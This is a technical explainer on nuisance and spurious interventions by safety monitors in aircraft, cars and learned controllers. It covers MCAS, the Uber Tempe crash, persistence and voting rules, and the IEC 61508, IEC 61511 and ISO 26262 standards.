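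This was a spurious trip because it began with a failed unit. The pitch-down required both that failure and a weakness in the flight computers' logic. The same type of unit had produced spikes on two other flights without causing a pitch-down. The investigators knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. That is a very low nuisance rate for this field, but the single event still injured 119 people.

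The second case is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added it because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. In manual flight with the flaps up, if the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

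On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error during an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could act again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, false readings triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

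Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 report on the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction were wrong. Pilots could disable MCAS with two cut-out switches, and another crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before. The crew of Flight 610 did not, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

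Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which the pilots could correct, but the more than 20 activations on Lion Air Flight 610 were fatal together. Counting them as separate, moderate interventions would understate the danger of repetition. If a monitor can trigger again as soon as it returns control, a safety analysis has to consider the whole sequence.

### What carries over to a learned controller

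Unneeded braking can harm following traffic in the same way when a runtime monitor overrides a learned policy. The evidence suggests that short slowdowns of 5–20 mph rarely cause a crash, while a full stop in a traffic lane is much more dangerous. Whether the backup controller slows the car briefly or stops it matters as much as how often it acts.

The rates apply much less well to learned policies, because they depend on who or what is driving. NHTSA and FMCSA report that in the Virginia Tech study, drivers had reacted before the alert in 84% of automatic braking events. Many interventions therefore added to braking that had already begun, and a learned policy may not start braking at the same moments.

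The low number of crashes among Teslas may not carry over either, because those drivers could cancel the braking with the accelerator, which a learned policy normally cannot do. The aviation cases are a warning because on both aircraft an automatic function kept acting on false data against the wishes of trained pilots, who at least had some means of resisting it.

The Tesla record also shows that a driving function can brake unnecessarily when no monitor is involved. An emergency-braking monitor cannot correct this, because it can only add braking. A passenger in a car with a learned policy therefore experiences unneeded braking from both the policy and the monitor, and a company that counts only the monitor's interventions will underestimate the total. Fleet operators can measure the total better than a regulator can, because their cars can log every braking event, however mild, and the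 distance driven.

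## Design choices that lower the rate, and what they cost

Engineers can reduce nuisance interventions by setting a monitor to intervene later, only on stronger evidence, or more gently, but each of these changes removes some protection against real hazards. Better prediction and a stronger backup controller can reduce nuisance interventions with less loss of protection, but they need more computing, data or testing.

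### Waiting for an alarm to persist

The simplest change is to require an alarm to last for several time steps before the monitor acts, so that a single step of radar noise has no effect. The price is stopping distance. At speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$, a monitor that waits $\tau$ seconds must first raise the alarm at a distance of

$$d = v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop if it brakes immediately and 45 m if it waits one second first. The table shows what happens if the designers add a wait but still raise the alarm 27 m from a stationary object.

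| Wait | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 25 m | None; the car just stops in time |
| 0.3 s | 21 m | 8 m/s (29 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 17 m | 11 m/s (41 km/h) |
| 1 s | 7 m | 17 m/s (61 km/h) |

The designers can avoid these collisions by raising the alarm at 45 m, provided the sensors can detect the object that far away. The brakes then come on at 25 m, as they would without a wait. But this doesn't help with objects that first appear closer than 45 m. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, a car without the wait can stop, while a car with it hits them at 56 km/h.

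Requiring an alarm to last $k$ consecutive steps before the monitor overrides the policy filters out brief false alarms better than long ones. If a false alarm continues into the next step with probability $q$, the rule lets through a share $q^{k-1}$ of false alarms. For random noise with $q = 0.001$, a three-step rule lets through one in a million. For a drain cover that triggers the radar for ten steps on average, $q$ is 0.9 and the same rule lets through 81%. A ten-step rule, which takes about a second, still lets through 39%.

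In the Virginia Tech truck study, a short wait before braking might have prevented much of the very brief braking for invalid objects, but little of the unneeded braking for valid objects, which was more common.

A persistence rule also has to check readings throughout the waiting period. Otherwise it can accept a second false reading that arrives just as the wait ends. The flight computers on Qantas Flight 72 accepted such a reading.

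### The one-second wait in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber had tried to limit false alarms.

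Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit). It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her to do so. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

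If the danger remained after one second and braking could prevent the collision, the car braked up to its limits. If braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
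| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the software expected to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and the one-second suppression began |
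| 0.2 | 41 mph | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The software discarded an object's movement history whenever its classification changed, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore failed to predict the woman's path, although it had detected her more than five seconds before the crash.

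Uber had some reason to worry about hard braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures do not show how many of those crashes followed unneeded braking.

Removing the one-second wait alone would probably not have saved the woman. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. If it had started braking at once but kept to its jerk limit, which restricted how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. If the car had immediately used all the grip that police measured on that road (0.92 g), it would have stopped just short of her. This arithmetic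 ignores any delay in the brakes, but it suggests that the jerk limit mattered at least as much as the wait.

The car also had a separate monitor, Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

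The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate supervision of operators. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash.

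The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression delay may be reasonable in a system under development, where designers expect errors. It objected to combining this delay with withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, and found that withholding it increased the risk of testing on public roads. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without replacing all of its capabilities removed a layer of protection.

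Uber then phased out the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash and kept Volvo's system switched on. It reported no increase in hard braking from false detections, but this is weak evidence for faster roads because by then Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's movement history. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, a much larger gain than removing the wait could provide.

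### Requiring sensors to agree

Requiring two sensors to agree can reduce false alarms without adding a fixed delay, but the monitor then misses more hazards. In the table, each sensor raises a false alarm in one in 1,000 safe steps and misses 1% of hazards, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule for acting | False alarms per safe step | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
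| Both of two sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 500 | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% |

The two-of-three rule improves on a single sensor in both columns, which is why it is attractive despite the cost of two extra sensors. (Functional safety engineers use related formulas for spurious trips caused by failed sensors.)

Real sensors often make the same mistake at the same time. If one false alarm in ten comes from something that misleads both sensors, such as heavy spray, requiring both to agree still leaves one false alarm in 10,000 steps, 100 times the figure in the table. Shared blind spots also increase the number of hazards that a two-of-three rule misses. Sensors that work on different principles, such as radar and a camera, are less likely to share errors than two identical radars.

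Designers also have to choose what the sensors must agree on before the monitor brakes. In Tempe, radar and lidar detected an object within 0.4 seconds of each other, but the system kept changing how it classified the object. A rule that required a stable classification would have delayed braking. Requiring only that both sensors detect an object at the same position could have triggered braking earlier, but it would also cause more unnecessary braking for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

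After the crash, Uber let both Volvo's system and its own software command emergency braking, which is close to the "either of two" rule. This protects against a hazard that one system misses, but the car can brake for either system's false alarms.

### Predicting more exactly

A more exact prediction lets the monitor override the policy in fewer states without missing more hazards. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated five-joint robot arm, using a monitor that checked whether the arm might enter a forbidden region.

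The arm's sensors had known maximum errors, so the monitor tracked the set of all positions consistent with their readings and raised an alarm if any part of that set entered the forbidden region. This kind of monitor never misses a violation as long as the error limits are correct, but it raises false alarms if the set is larger than necessary.

The monitor described the set as a zonotope, a symmetric shape built from a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_k$:

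$$Z = \{\,c + d_1 g_1 + \dots + d_k g_k \;:\; -1 \le d_i \le 1\,\}$$

Each new measurement adds vectors, which would soon make the calculation too slow, so the monitor must keep replacing the shape with a simpler one that encloses it. Engineers normally choose one of several methods for this and use it for the whole run. Krsmanović and colleagues instead let the monitor choose among four methods at each step. The table gives the median false-alarm rates over 20 test runs, with the same limit on the size of the description.

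| How the monitor chose a method | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Best single method for the whole run | 29.68% |
| Best method for the current step | 1.96% |
| Search over five steps, with predicted measurements | 1.78% |
| One small neural network | 5.08% |
| Three networks, with a short search when they disagreed | 1.79% |

Switching between methods produced nearly all of the gain, and looking ahead added little. When the monitor searched, it chose the same method in about 85% of steps, even though that method was one of the worst when used alone. It seems to work well only after another method has put the shape into a suitable form.

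No version missed a violation in about 700,000 monitored events. Every method the neural networks can choose encloses the original set, so a poor choice can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation. This design lets a monitor use a learned component without relying on it for safety.

The false-alarm rates were measured against a monitor that never simplified its set, not against the arm's true position, so they include only the false alarms that simplification adds and exclude those caused by sensor uncertainty. At ten steps a second, even a 1.78% rate would mean about 640 steps with false alarms every hour if the arm were always safe.

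The searches take more computing time than the fixed methods. Because they were slow on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, Krsmanović and colleagues trained the networks to imitate them. The networks ran nearly as fast as the fixed methods, but a single network sometimes failed on unfamiliar runs, so they added the vote and the occasional search.

### Thresholds that vary with conditions

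A fixed threshold has to suit the worst conditions in the operational design domain. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s², and 40 m on a wet one, where it can brake at only 5 m/s². A monitor that always assumes a wet road will therefore intervene 15 m too early on a dry one, removing three quarters of a second in which the policy could have braked or steered.

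A monitor that estimates road grip can wait longer before braking on dry roads. But if it mistakes a wet road for a dry one and starts braking 25 m from the obstacle, the car reaches the obstacle at 12 m/s (44 km/h). Designers can limit this risk by having the monitor assume the road is wet unless there is strong evidence that it is dry, although this brings back some of the nuisance interventions.

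Designers can also vary the monitor's caution according to how much data they have about a situation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hidden Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states that the sensors observe imperfectly. The model gives each probability of moving between states as a range instead of a single number. The monitor calculates the highest risk consistent with these ranges and raises an alarm if that risk exceeds a threshold.

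The ranges are narrow for situations that appear often in the training data and wide for rare ones. The monitor therefore raises alarms more readily in unfamiliar situations, and some of these alarms will be unneeded. To reduce unneeded alarms, the training method collects more simulated data around observations whose risk is uncertain. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states.

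Skurka and colleagues tested the monitor on models of an aircraft landing near ground traffic, two robots avoiding each other and a game of snakes and ladders. They compared it with an ideal monitor, which makes the best possible risk estimate from the same imperfect observations. On the smaller models, the new monitor's false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's, and it missed fewer violations at every threshold. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders that hid some relevant variables from the training method.

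In one robot test, a monitor that used single probabilities instead of ranges underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases. It would raise fewer alarms at the same threshold, but partly because it would miss dangerous cases. Using ranges removes much of this problem but takes more computing time, about 20 milliseconds per risk estimate instead of 1.8. On one of the largest aircraft models, the method did not finish within 12 hours, and on another, every monitor tested was far from the ideal one.

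### Abstaining when the monitor is uncertain

Some monitors can reject their own predictions when the evidence is weak. An early example, *Neural Predictive Monitoring* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2019), trained neural networks to predict whether a system could reach an unsafe state. A statistical test then compared each prediction with earlier examples and rejected it if it looked unreliable.

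The test caught almost all of the networks' errors but also rejected many correct predictions. For a simulated helicopter, the network made about 82 errors in 10,000 predictions. The test rejected about 988 of the 10,000, including 80 of the errors, so more than 900 of the rejected predictions were correct. Across five systems, it rejected between 3.46% and 9.88% of all predictions.

Bortolussi and colleagues reduced the rate to between 0.51% and 2.74% by finding the correct answers for rejected cases and retraining the networks on them. Adding the same number of random examples helped much less. Each round of labeling and retraining took from ten minutes to more than two hours, all before deployment. At runtime, the test took no more than about two milliseconds.

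Abstaining when uncertain reduces nuisance interventions only if the monitor then lets the controller continue. A monitor that brakes after every rejected prediction will brake in many safe states that the network had classified correctly. But if the monitor doesn't intervene, it will miss any real hazard among the rejected predictions. The best choice depends on who is in control while the monitor abstains.

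The designers of Auto GCAS on the F-16 ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid ground collisions. In practice, according to FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, the system leaves control with the pilot unless it is sure that the danger is real and that acting would make the aircraft safer.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft. Its techniques for setting nuisance criteria use a system in which the pilot, rather than the computer, starts the recovery. Designers can therefore base the criteria on how pilots use the manoeuvre as well as on calculations of what the aircraft can do.

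The ranking does not seem to have made the system ineffective. According to the FAA VAIL Project, no F-16 had flown into the ground under control in the more than eight years since the US Air Force installed Auto GCAS, and the system had many documented saves. This record is evidence of protection, but it does not measure the nuisance rate. For civil aviation, the FAA has evaluated a version NASA designed for small aircraft, testing both how well it prevents crashes and how often it acts inappropriately. In another report, the FAA says regulators must limit nuisance rates in normal flight as well as the probability of unsafe behaviour.

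The same ranking is harder to justify for a driverless car. A trained pilot is flying the aircraft when Auto GCAS does not intervene, whereas a car's monitor leaves control with a policy that nobody has fully verified. Uber's suppression also relied on a human, but the operator was not watching the road.

### Starting with a milder response

A monitor can respond gently to weak evidence and brake fully only when the evidence becomes stronger. This offsets some of the stopping distance that a persistence rule adds. If a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² during a one-second wait, it covers 19 m and slows to 18 m/s, then needs another 20 m to stop. The total is 39 m, compared with 45 m if the car doesn't brake during the wait.

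If the alarm clears after that second, the car has slowed by only 2 m/s. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react ends up 3 m closer, compared with 30 m if the car had braked to a standstill. RESCUE's scripted recovery likewise did less harm after a false alarm than a full reset did.

A gentler response may make the car slow down more often, since designers can be tempted to lower the threshold for a response that seems harmless. Designers also have to limit repetition, which made MCAS so dangerous. A car could lose most of its speed in a series of gentle slowdowns for the same shadow unless the monitor counts them as one event.

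A mild response also doesn't help when a hazard appears too close. The monitor then has to go straight to full braking, so designers still need to know how often it will brake fully when it doesn't need to.

### Intervening later with a stronger backup

A stronger backup controller enlarges the recoverable region, so the monitor can intervene later and the policy has more time to resolve the situation. Auto GCAS can intervene late partly because its recovery manoeuvre is so strong. For an aircraft diving at 30 degrees at a steady 200 m/s, a simple calculation gives a height loss of about 140 m in a 5g pull-up and 270 m in a 3g one, so the 5g pull-up can start about 1.4 seconds later.

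A car can sometimes steer around an obstacle that is too close for it to stop in time. At 20 m/s, a car that accelerates sideways at 6 m/s² moves 2 m to the side while travelling about 16 m forward, whereas stopping under full braking takes 25 m. A backup that can steer could therefore wait about 0.4 seconds longer before overriding the policy than one that only brakes.

If the backup can swerve, the monitor has to check that the next lane is free, and the engineers have to show that the car stays stable while it swerves and straightens. An unneeded swerve could also do more harm than unneeded braking. A stronger backup is likely to make nuisance interventions less frequent but more severe. It also leaves less room for error, because if a late intervention fails, there is no time for a second attempt.

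### Replacing, projecting or masking actions

How a monitor overrides a policy also affects how often it does so. Switches replace unsafe actions, safety filters project them onto the nearest safe ones, and some shields mask them in advance.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2023) compared these three types in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor drone. Replacement performed best on these tasks, although it was comparatively simple to build. Training went better when the policy received a penalty each time the safety check intervened.

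Intervention counts are hard to compare across the three types. If a policy proposes slightly too much acceleration for ten consecutive steps, a filter may log ten small changes, while a switch that keeps control for a second may log one long override. A mask may log nothing, because the policy cannot propose a forbidden action. Engineers can make the comparison fairer by recording how often the mask removed the action the policy would otherwise have selected, and measuring how far each type moves the machine from the path it would have followed under the policy alone.

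Penalising interventions during training can reduce their number without making the monitor less sensitive, and it discourages the policy from relying on the monitor to correct it. But the policy may also learn to avoid safe manoeuvres that a cautious monitor would have blocked. A self-driving car would then have fewer nuisance interventions but still brake early or refuse to pass a parked lorry, so engineers need to measure both how well it completes its trips and how often the monitor intervenes.

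## Spurious trips in functional safety standards

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, sets numerical limits for missed interventions but not for nuisance ones, although designers may trade one against the other. The standard deals mainly with failures of parts in plants where stopping the equipment normally makes it safe.

### IEC 61508 and the "safe" failure

The process, railway, machinery and car industries have standards derived from IEC 61508. That standard separates the equipment and its ordinary control system from the safety functions that act when control fails. In a self-driving car, the learned policy would be the ordinary control system and emergency braking would be a safety function.

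The table shows the limits that Lundteigen (2026) gives for each safety integrity level in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

| Level | Share of demands missed, for functions with less than one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
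| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Both columns limit failures to act, but not how often the function acts without need. A monitor that brakes a car needlessly once a day could therefore have the same level as one that never does. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Concepts and Requirements* that the numbers also apply only to random hardware failures. For design and software errors, the standard relies on requirements for how engineers work.

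The standard has no column for spurious trips because it classes the failures that cause them as safe. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, quotes its definition of a safe failure as one that "results in the spurious operation of the safety function" and so puts or keeps the equipment in a safe state. A failure that only makes such an operation more likely also counts as safe. A dangerous failure stops the function from acting on a demand.

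The standard even gives credit for failures that cause trips. One way to decide how much redundancy a device needs is to calculate its safe failure fraction:

$$\text{safe failure fraction} = \frac{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

Here $\lambda_S$ is the rate of safe failures, $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, and $\lambda_{DU}$ is the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. According to Lundteigen, only safe failures that trip the system count.

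Suppose a programmable sensor without a backup has two undetected dangerous failures per million hours and no detected ones. If it also has two failures per million hours that cause trips, the fraction is 50%, and the standard does not allow engineers to use it alone. With eight such failures, the fraction is 80% and the sensor qualifies for level 1. With 20, it is 91% and the sensor qualifies for level 2, but it trips ten times as often as it did with two and is no less likely to miss a demand. The sensor still has to meet the limits in the table above. Manufacturers with extensive operating records can use another route that ignores the fraction.

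These rules come from the second edition, published in 2010, which Lundteigen's chapter still treated as current in July 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition. The final text of its part 2 reached the formal approval stage on 29 May 2026, according to *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a page from Albania's standards directorate (DPS).

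### IEC 61511 and the maximum trip rate

IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries, and it covers trips more fully. Ye reports that it requires each safety function's specification to state a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate". This requirement is in the 2016 edition, which IEC (2026) still sells as part of a set, with a 2017 amendment.

The standard doesn't set the maximum spurious trip rate or provide a formula for the rate. One plant owner could allow a trip every year and another a trip every 50 years, and both would comply. Ye finds that safety engineers often ignore the requirement because they concentrate on the integrity level. Risknowlogy's *Spurious Trip Level (STL)* proposes a separate scale for trips, but this is the consultancy's own scheme and not part of either standard.

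### What the formulas count

A sensor can raise a false signal without stopping the plant, so engineers need to know which event a spurious activation rate describes. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes three events. A spurious operation is the activation of a single element, such as a sensor, without a demand. A spurious trip occurs when such activations trigger the whole safety function, and a spurious shutdown occurs when part or all of the process stops.

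Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list three causes of spurious trips. Parts can fail in a way that activates them. Designers may also make the system trip when a self-test finds a dangerous fault, which turns a possible missed demand into a trip. The third cause is a false demand, such as when a flame detector reacts to reflected sunlight or a welder's torch.

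In a false demand, no part has failed. Lundteigen and Rausand still call the result a spurious trip, but under the narrower definition used here it is a nuisance intervention without a fault. The well-known formulas cover only trips caused by failed parts, so they leave out false demands.

Suppose a sensor fails and falsely signals danger once every 100,000 hours on average, a rate $\lambda$ of 0.00001 per hour, and takes 24 hours to repair. A safety function that relies on this sensor alone has spurious trips at the same rate, about once every 11 years of continuous operation.

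With two sensors and one-out-of-two voting, either can trigger the function. Ye gives the example of two shut-off valves on one pipe. Closing either valve stops the flow, so an unwanted closure of either valve also stops it. The trip rate doubles:

$$2\lambda = 0.00002 \text{ per hour}$$

With three sensors and two-out-of-three voting, one failed sensor does not cause a trip. One of the three fails at a rate of $3\lambda$. A trip then follows only if one of the other two also fails during the repair time $\tau$, which has a probability of about $2\lambda\tau$. Multiplying the two gives

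$$6\lambda^2\tau = 6 \times (0.00001)^2 \times 24 = 0.0000000144 \text{ per hour}$$

or about one trip in 7,900 years. This result depends on the sensors failing independently. In practice, one cause, such as a voltage surge or a calibration error, can affect all three at once. Engineers usually represent this with a common-cause share $\beta$, and the formula becomes

$$6\,(1-\beta)^2\lambda^2\tau + \beta\lambda$$

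If $\beta$ is 5%, the first term is 0.000000013 per hour and the second is 0.0000005 per hour. Common causes then produce 97% of all trips, and the total rate is 36 times higher, at about one trip in 220 years. Halving the repair time would reduce the total by about 1%, while halving the common-cause share would reduce it by almost half.

The 5% figure is an assumption, and it is hard to replace with a measured one. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating the share for dangerous failures, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that it may not suit trips, because the two can have different causes. For example, a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but can't make it close too early. The estimated trip rate also depends on the model. The PDS method, another set of formulas in their comparison, doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting, which nearly doubles the rate.

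The total trip rate is the sum of the rates for the sensors, the logic and the devices that carry out the trip, such as valves or brakes. A single brake controller that trips once in a million hours would cause about twice as many trips as the three voting sensors.

### The opposite effect on missed demands

Voting that prevents spurious trips can make missed demands more likely. A function that acts when any $k$ of its $n$ sensors signal danger can still act after $n-k$ dangerous sensor failures, and it can receive $k-1$ false signals without tripping. One-out-of-two voting therefore tolerates one dangerous failure but no false signals, while two-out-of-two voting does the reverse.

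The table applies Ye's formulas to both kinds of error. For missed demands, it assumes that each sensor has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours and that engineers test it every 10,000 hours.

| Voting | Trips per million hours, independent failures | Trips per million hours, 5% common cause | Demands missed, independent failures | Demands missed, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
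| One sensor | 10 | 10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| One out of two | 20 | 20 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Two out of two | 0.005 | 0.50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two out of three | 0.014 | 0.51 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,900 |

Two-out-of-three voting is the compromise. When common-cause failures are included, it misses slightly more demands than one-out-of-two voting but trips spuriously about 39 times less often. A plant with one such system might never have a spurious trip from its sensors, while a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have about two a year.

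Failed sensors may be a minor source of nuisance interventions by a car's monitor. The illustrative monitor with one false alarm in a million safe steps produced 0.036 nuisance interventions an hour, 3,600 times the trip rate of the single sensor here. In Lundteigen and Rausand's scheme, these interventions would be false demands. Their formula adds the rate of false demands to the total, whatever the voting arrangement.

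### Availability or safety

Engineers often treat spurious trips as a matter of availability, the share of time in which equipment can do its job. A tripped plant is in its safe state, so nobody gets hurt, and the lost production already gives the owner a financial reason to prevent trips. The offshore industry's reliability database, OREDA, classes spurious activations as critical failures, but according to Lundteigen and Rausand it does so because they affect production. Another argument for keeping trips out of the safety calculation is that a limit on them could lead designers to require more agreement between sensors, which would make the system miss more demands.

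A spurious trip can still create risk after the plant stops, because someone has to restart it. Lundteigen and Rausand list extra stress on components and a higher risk of hazardous events during start-up. Ye adds that people can make mistakes while they investigate and restart, and that operators who no longer trust a safety function may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists two main functions of a safety system: responding to demands and avoiding spurious activation.

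Even a little bypassing can cancel the benefit of redundancy. In the table, one-out-of-two voting misses one demand in 3,600. If frequent trips lead operators to switch the function off 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, it misses about one in 97, more than a single sensor that nobody bypasses. The standards require other safeguards while a function is out of service, so the actual loss of protection depends on how well those work.

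The dispute over restarts depends on how often a restart causes an accident. With one demand every 10,000 hours, the one-out-of-two arrangement would miss 0.028 demands per million hours and cause 20 restarts. The restarts would lead to as many accidents as the missed demands if about one restart in 700 caused an accident. With two-out-of-three voting, that figure is about one in 15. Ye and Lundteigen and Rausand explain how trips can cause harm but do not measure how often they do, so their arguments show that trips belong in the safety analysis but not how much weight to give them.

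Treating trips as an availability matter also assumes that stopping is safe. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, an engineering blog post, points out that nobody can classify a component's failure without knowing what the safety function is meant to achieve. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates during normal driving, which creates a hazard even though the airbag does exactly what it would do in a crash.

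### ISO 26262 and unintended braking

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, starts from the hazards that malfunctioning electronics can cause, including both unintended braking and loss of braking. Engineers rate each hazardous event for the severity of the injuries, the exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm) and the controllability (how easily the driver or others involved could avoid the harm).

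| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99% of people could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | – | More than 10% of operating time | – |

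The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard assigns the level using a table that is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a broken radar makes a driverless car brake to a standstill on a motorway. Engineers might rate severity at 3 because a lorry could hit the car at speed, and exposure at 4 if traffic often follows closely. They might rate controllability at 3 because the passengers cannot cancel the braking and many following drivers could not stop in time. The total of 10 gives level D. If the design allowed only a brief slowdown that almost every following driver could handle, severity might fall to 2 and controllability to 1, for a total of 7 and level A. The backup manoeuvre therefore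 affects how strict the hardware requirements are.

The ratings also depend on whether a human is driving. In an ordinary car, a loss of automatic emergency braking can receive a low rating because the driver is still expected to brake, while unintended braking can receive a high one. In a driverless car, both failures can receive high ratings. Engineers then cannot simply favour one error over the other, which is a reason to use an arrangement like two-out-of-three voting.

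For each hazard, engineers set a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard without need". ISO 26262 limits the average rate at which random hardware failures may violate that goal over the vehicle's operating life.

| Level of the safety goal | Target for random hardware failures that violate it |
|---|---|
| A | No numerical target |
| B | Fewer than $10^{-7}$ per hour (recommended) |
| C | Fewer than $10^{-7}$ per hour |
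| D | Fewer than $10^{-8}$ per hour |

Under these targets, failures that count as safe in a plant count as dangerous in a car. A sensor with a trip rate of 0.00001 per hour is acceptable under IEC 61508, and its trips raise its safe failure fraction. If each trip caused hard braking, the sensor's trip rate would be 1,000 times the level D target.

Two-out-of-three voting with a 5% common-cause share would still exceed the level D target by a factor of about 50 and the level C target by a factor of five. Engineers would have to cut the common-cause share to below about 0.9% to meet the level C target. Even three fully independent sensors would miss the level D target unless repair took less than about 17 hours. These figures let the sensors use the whole target, although the other hardware has to share it. A car can avoid some of this problem by leaving service as soon as one sensor fails,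 if it can do so without stopping in a traffic lane.

The targets cover random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that flips a bit or a connector that corrodes. They do not cover software errors, which ISO 26262 addresses through requirements for development and testing, or misjudgements by a perception system whose parts all work. For example, the Freightliner truck's braking for a steel plate would not count towards any of these rates.

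A monitor could meet the ISO 26262 level D target of one violation in 100 million hours and still brake unnecessarily every 28 hours, because the target covers only violations caused by broken parts, and the unnecessary braking is a mistake made by working ones. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such mistakes.

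## Rules for wrong interventions when nothing has failed

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published in 2022, covers road-vehicle hazards that arise while every part works as designed. For a braking monitor, it applies both to braking unnecessarily and to failing to brake in time.

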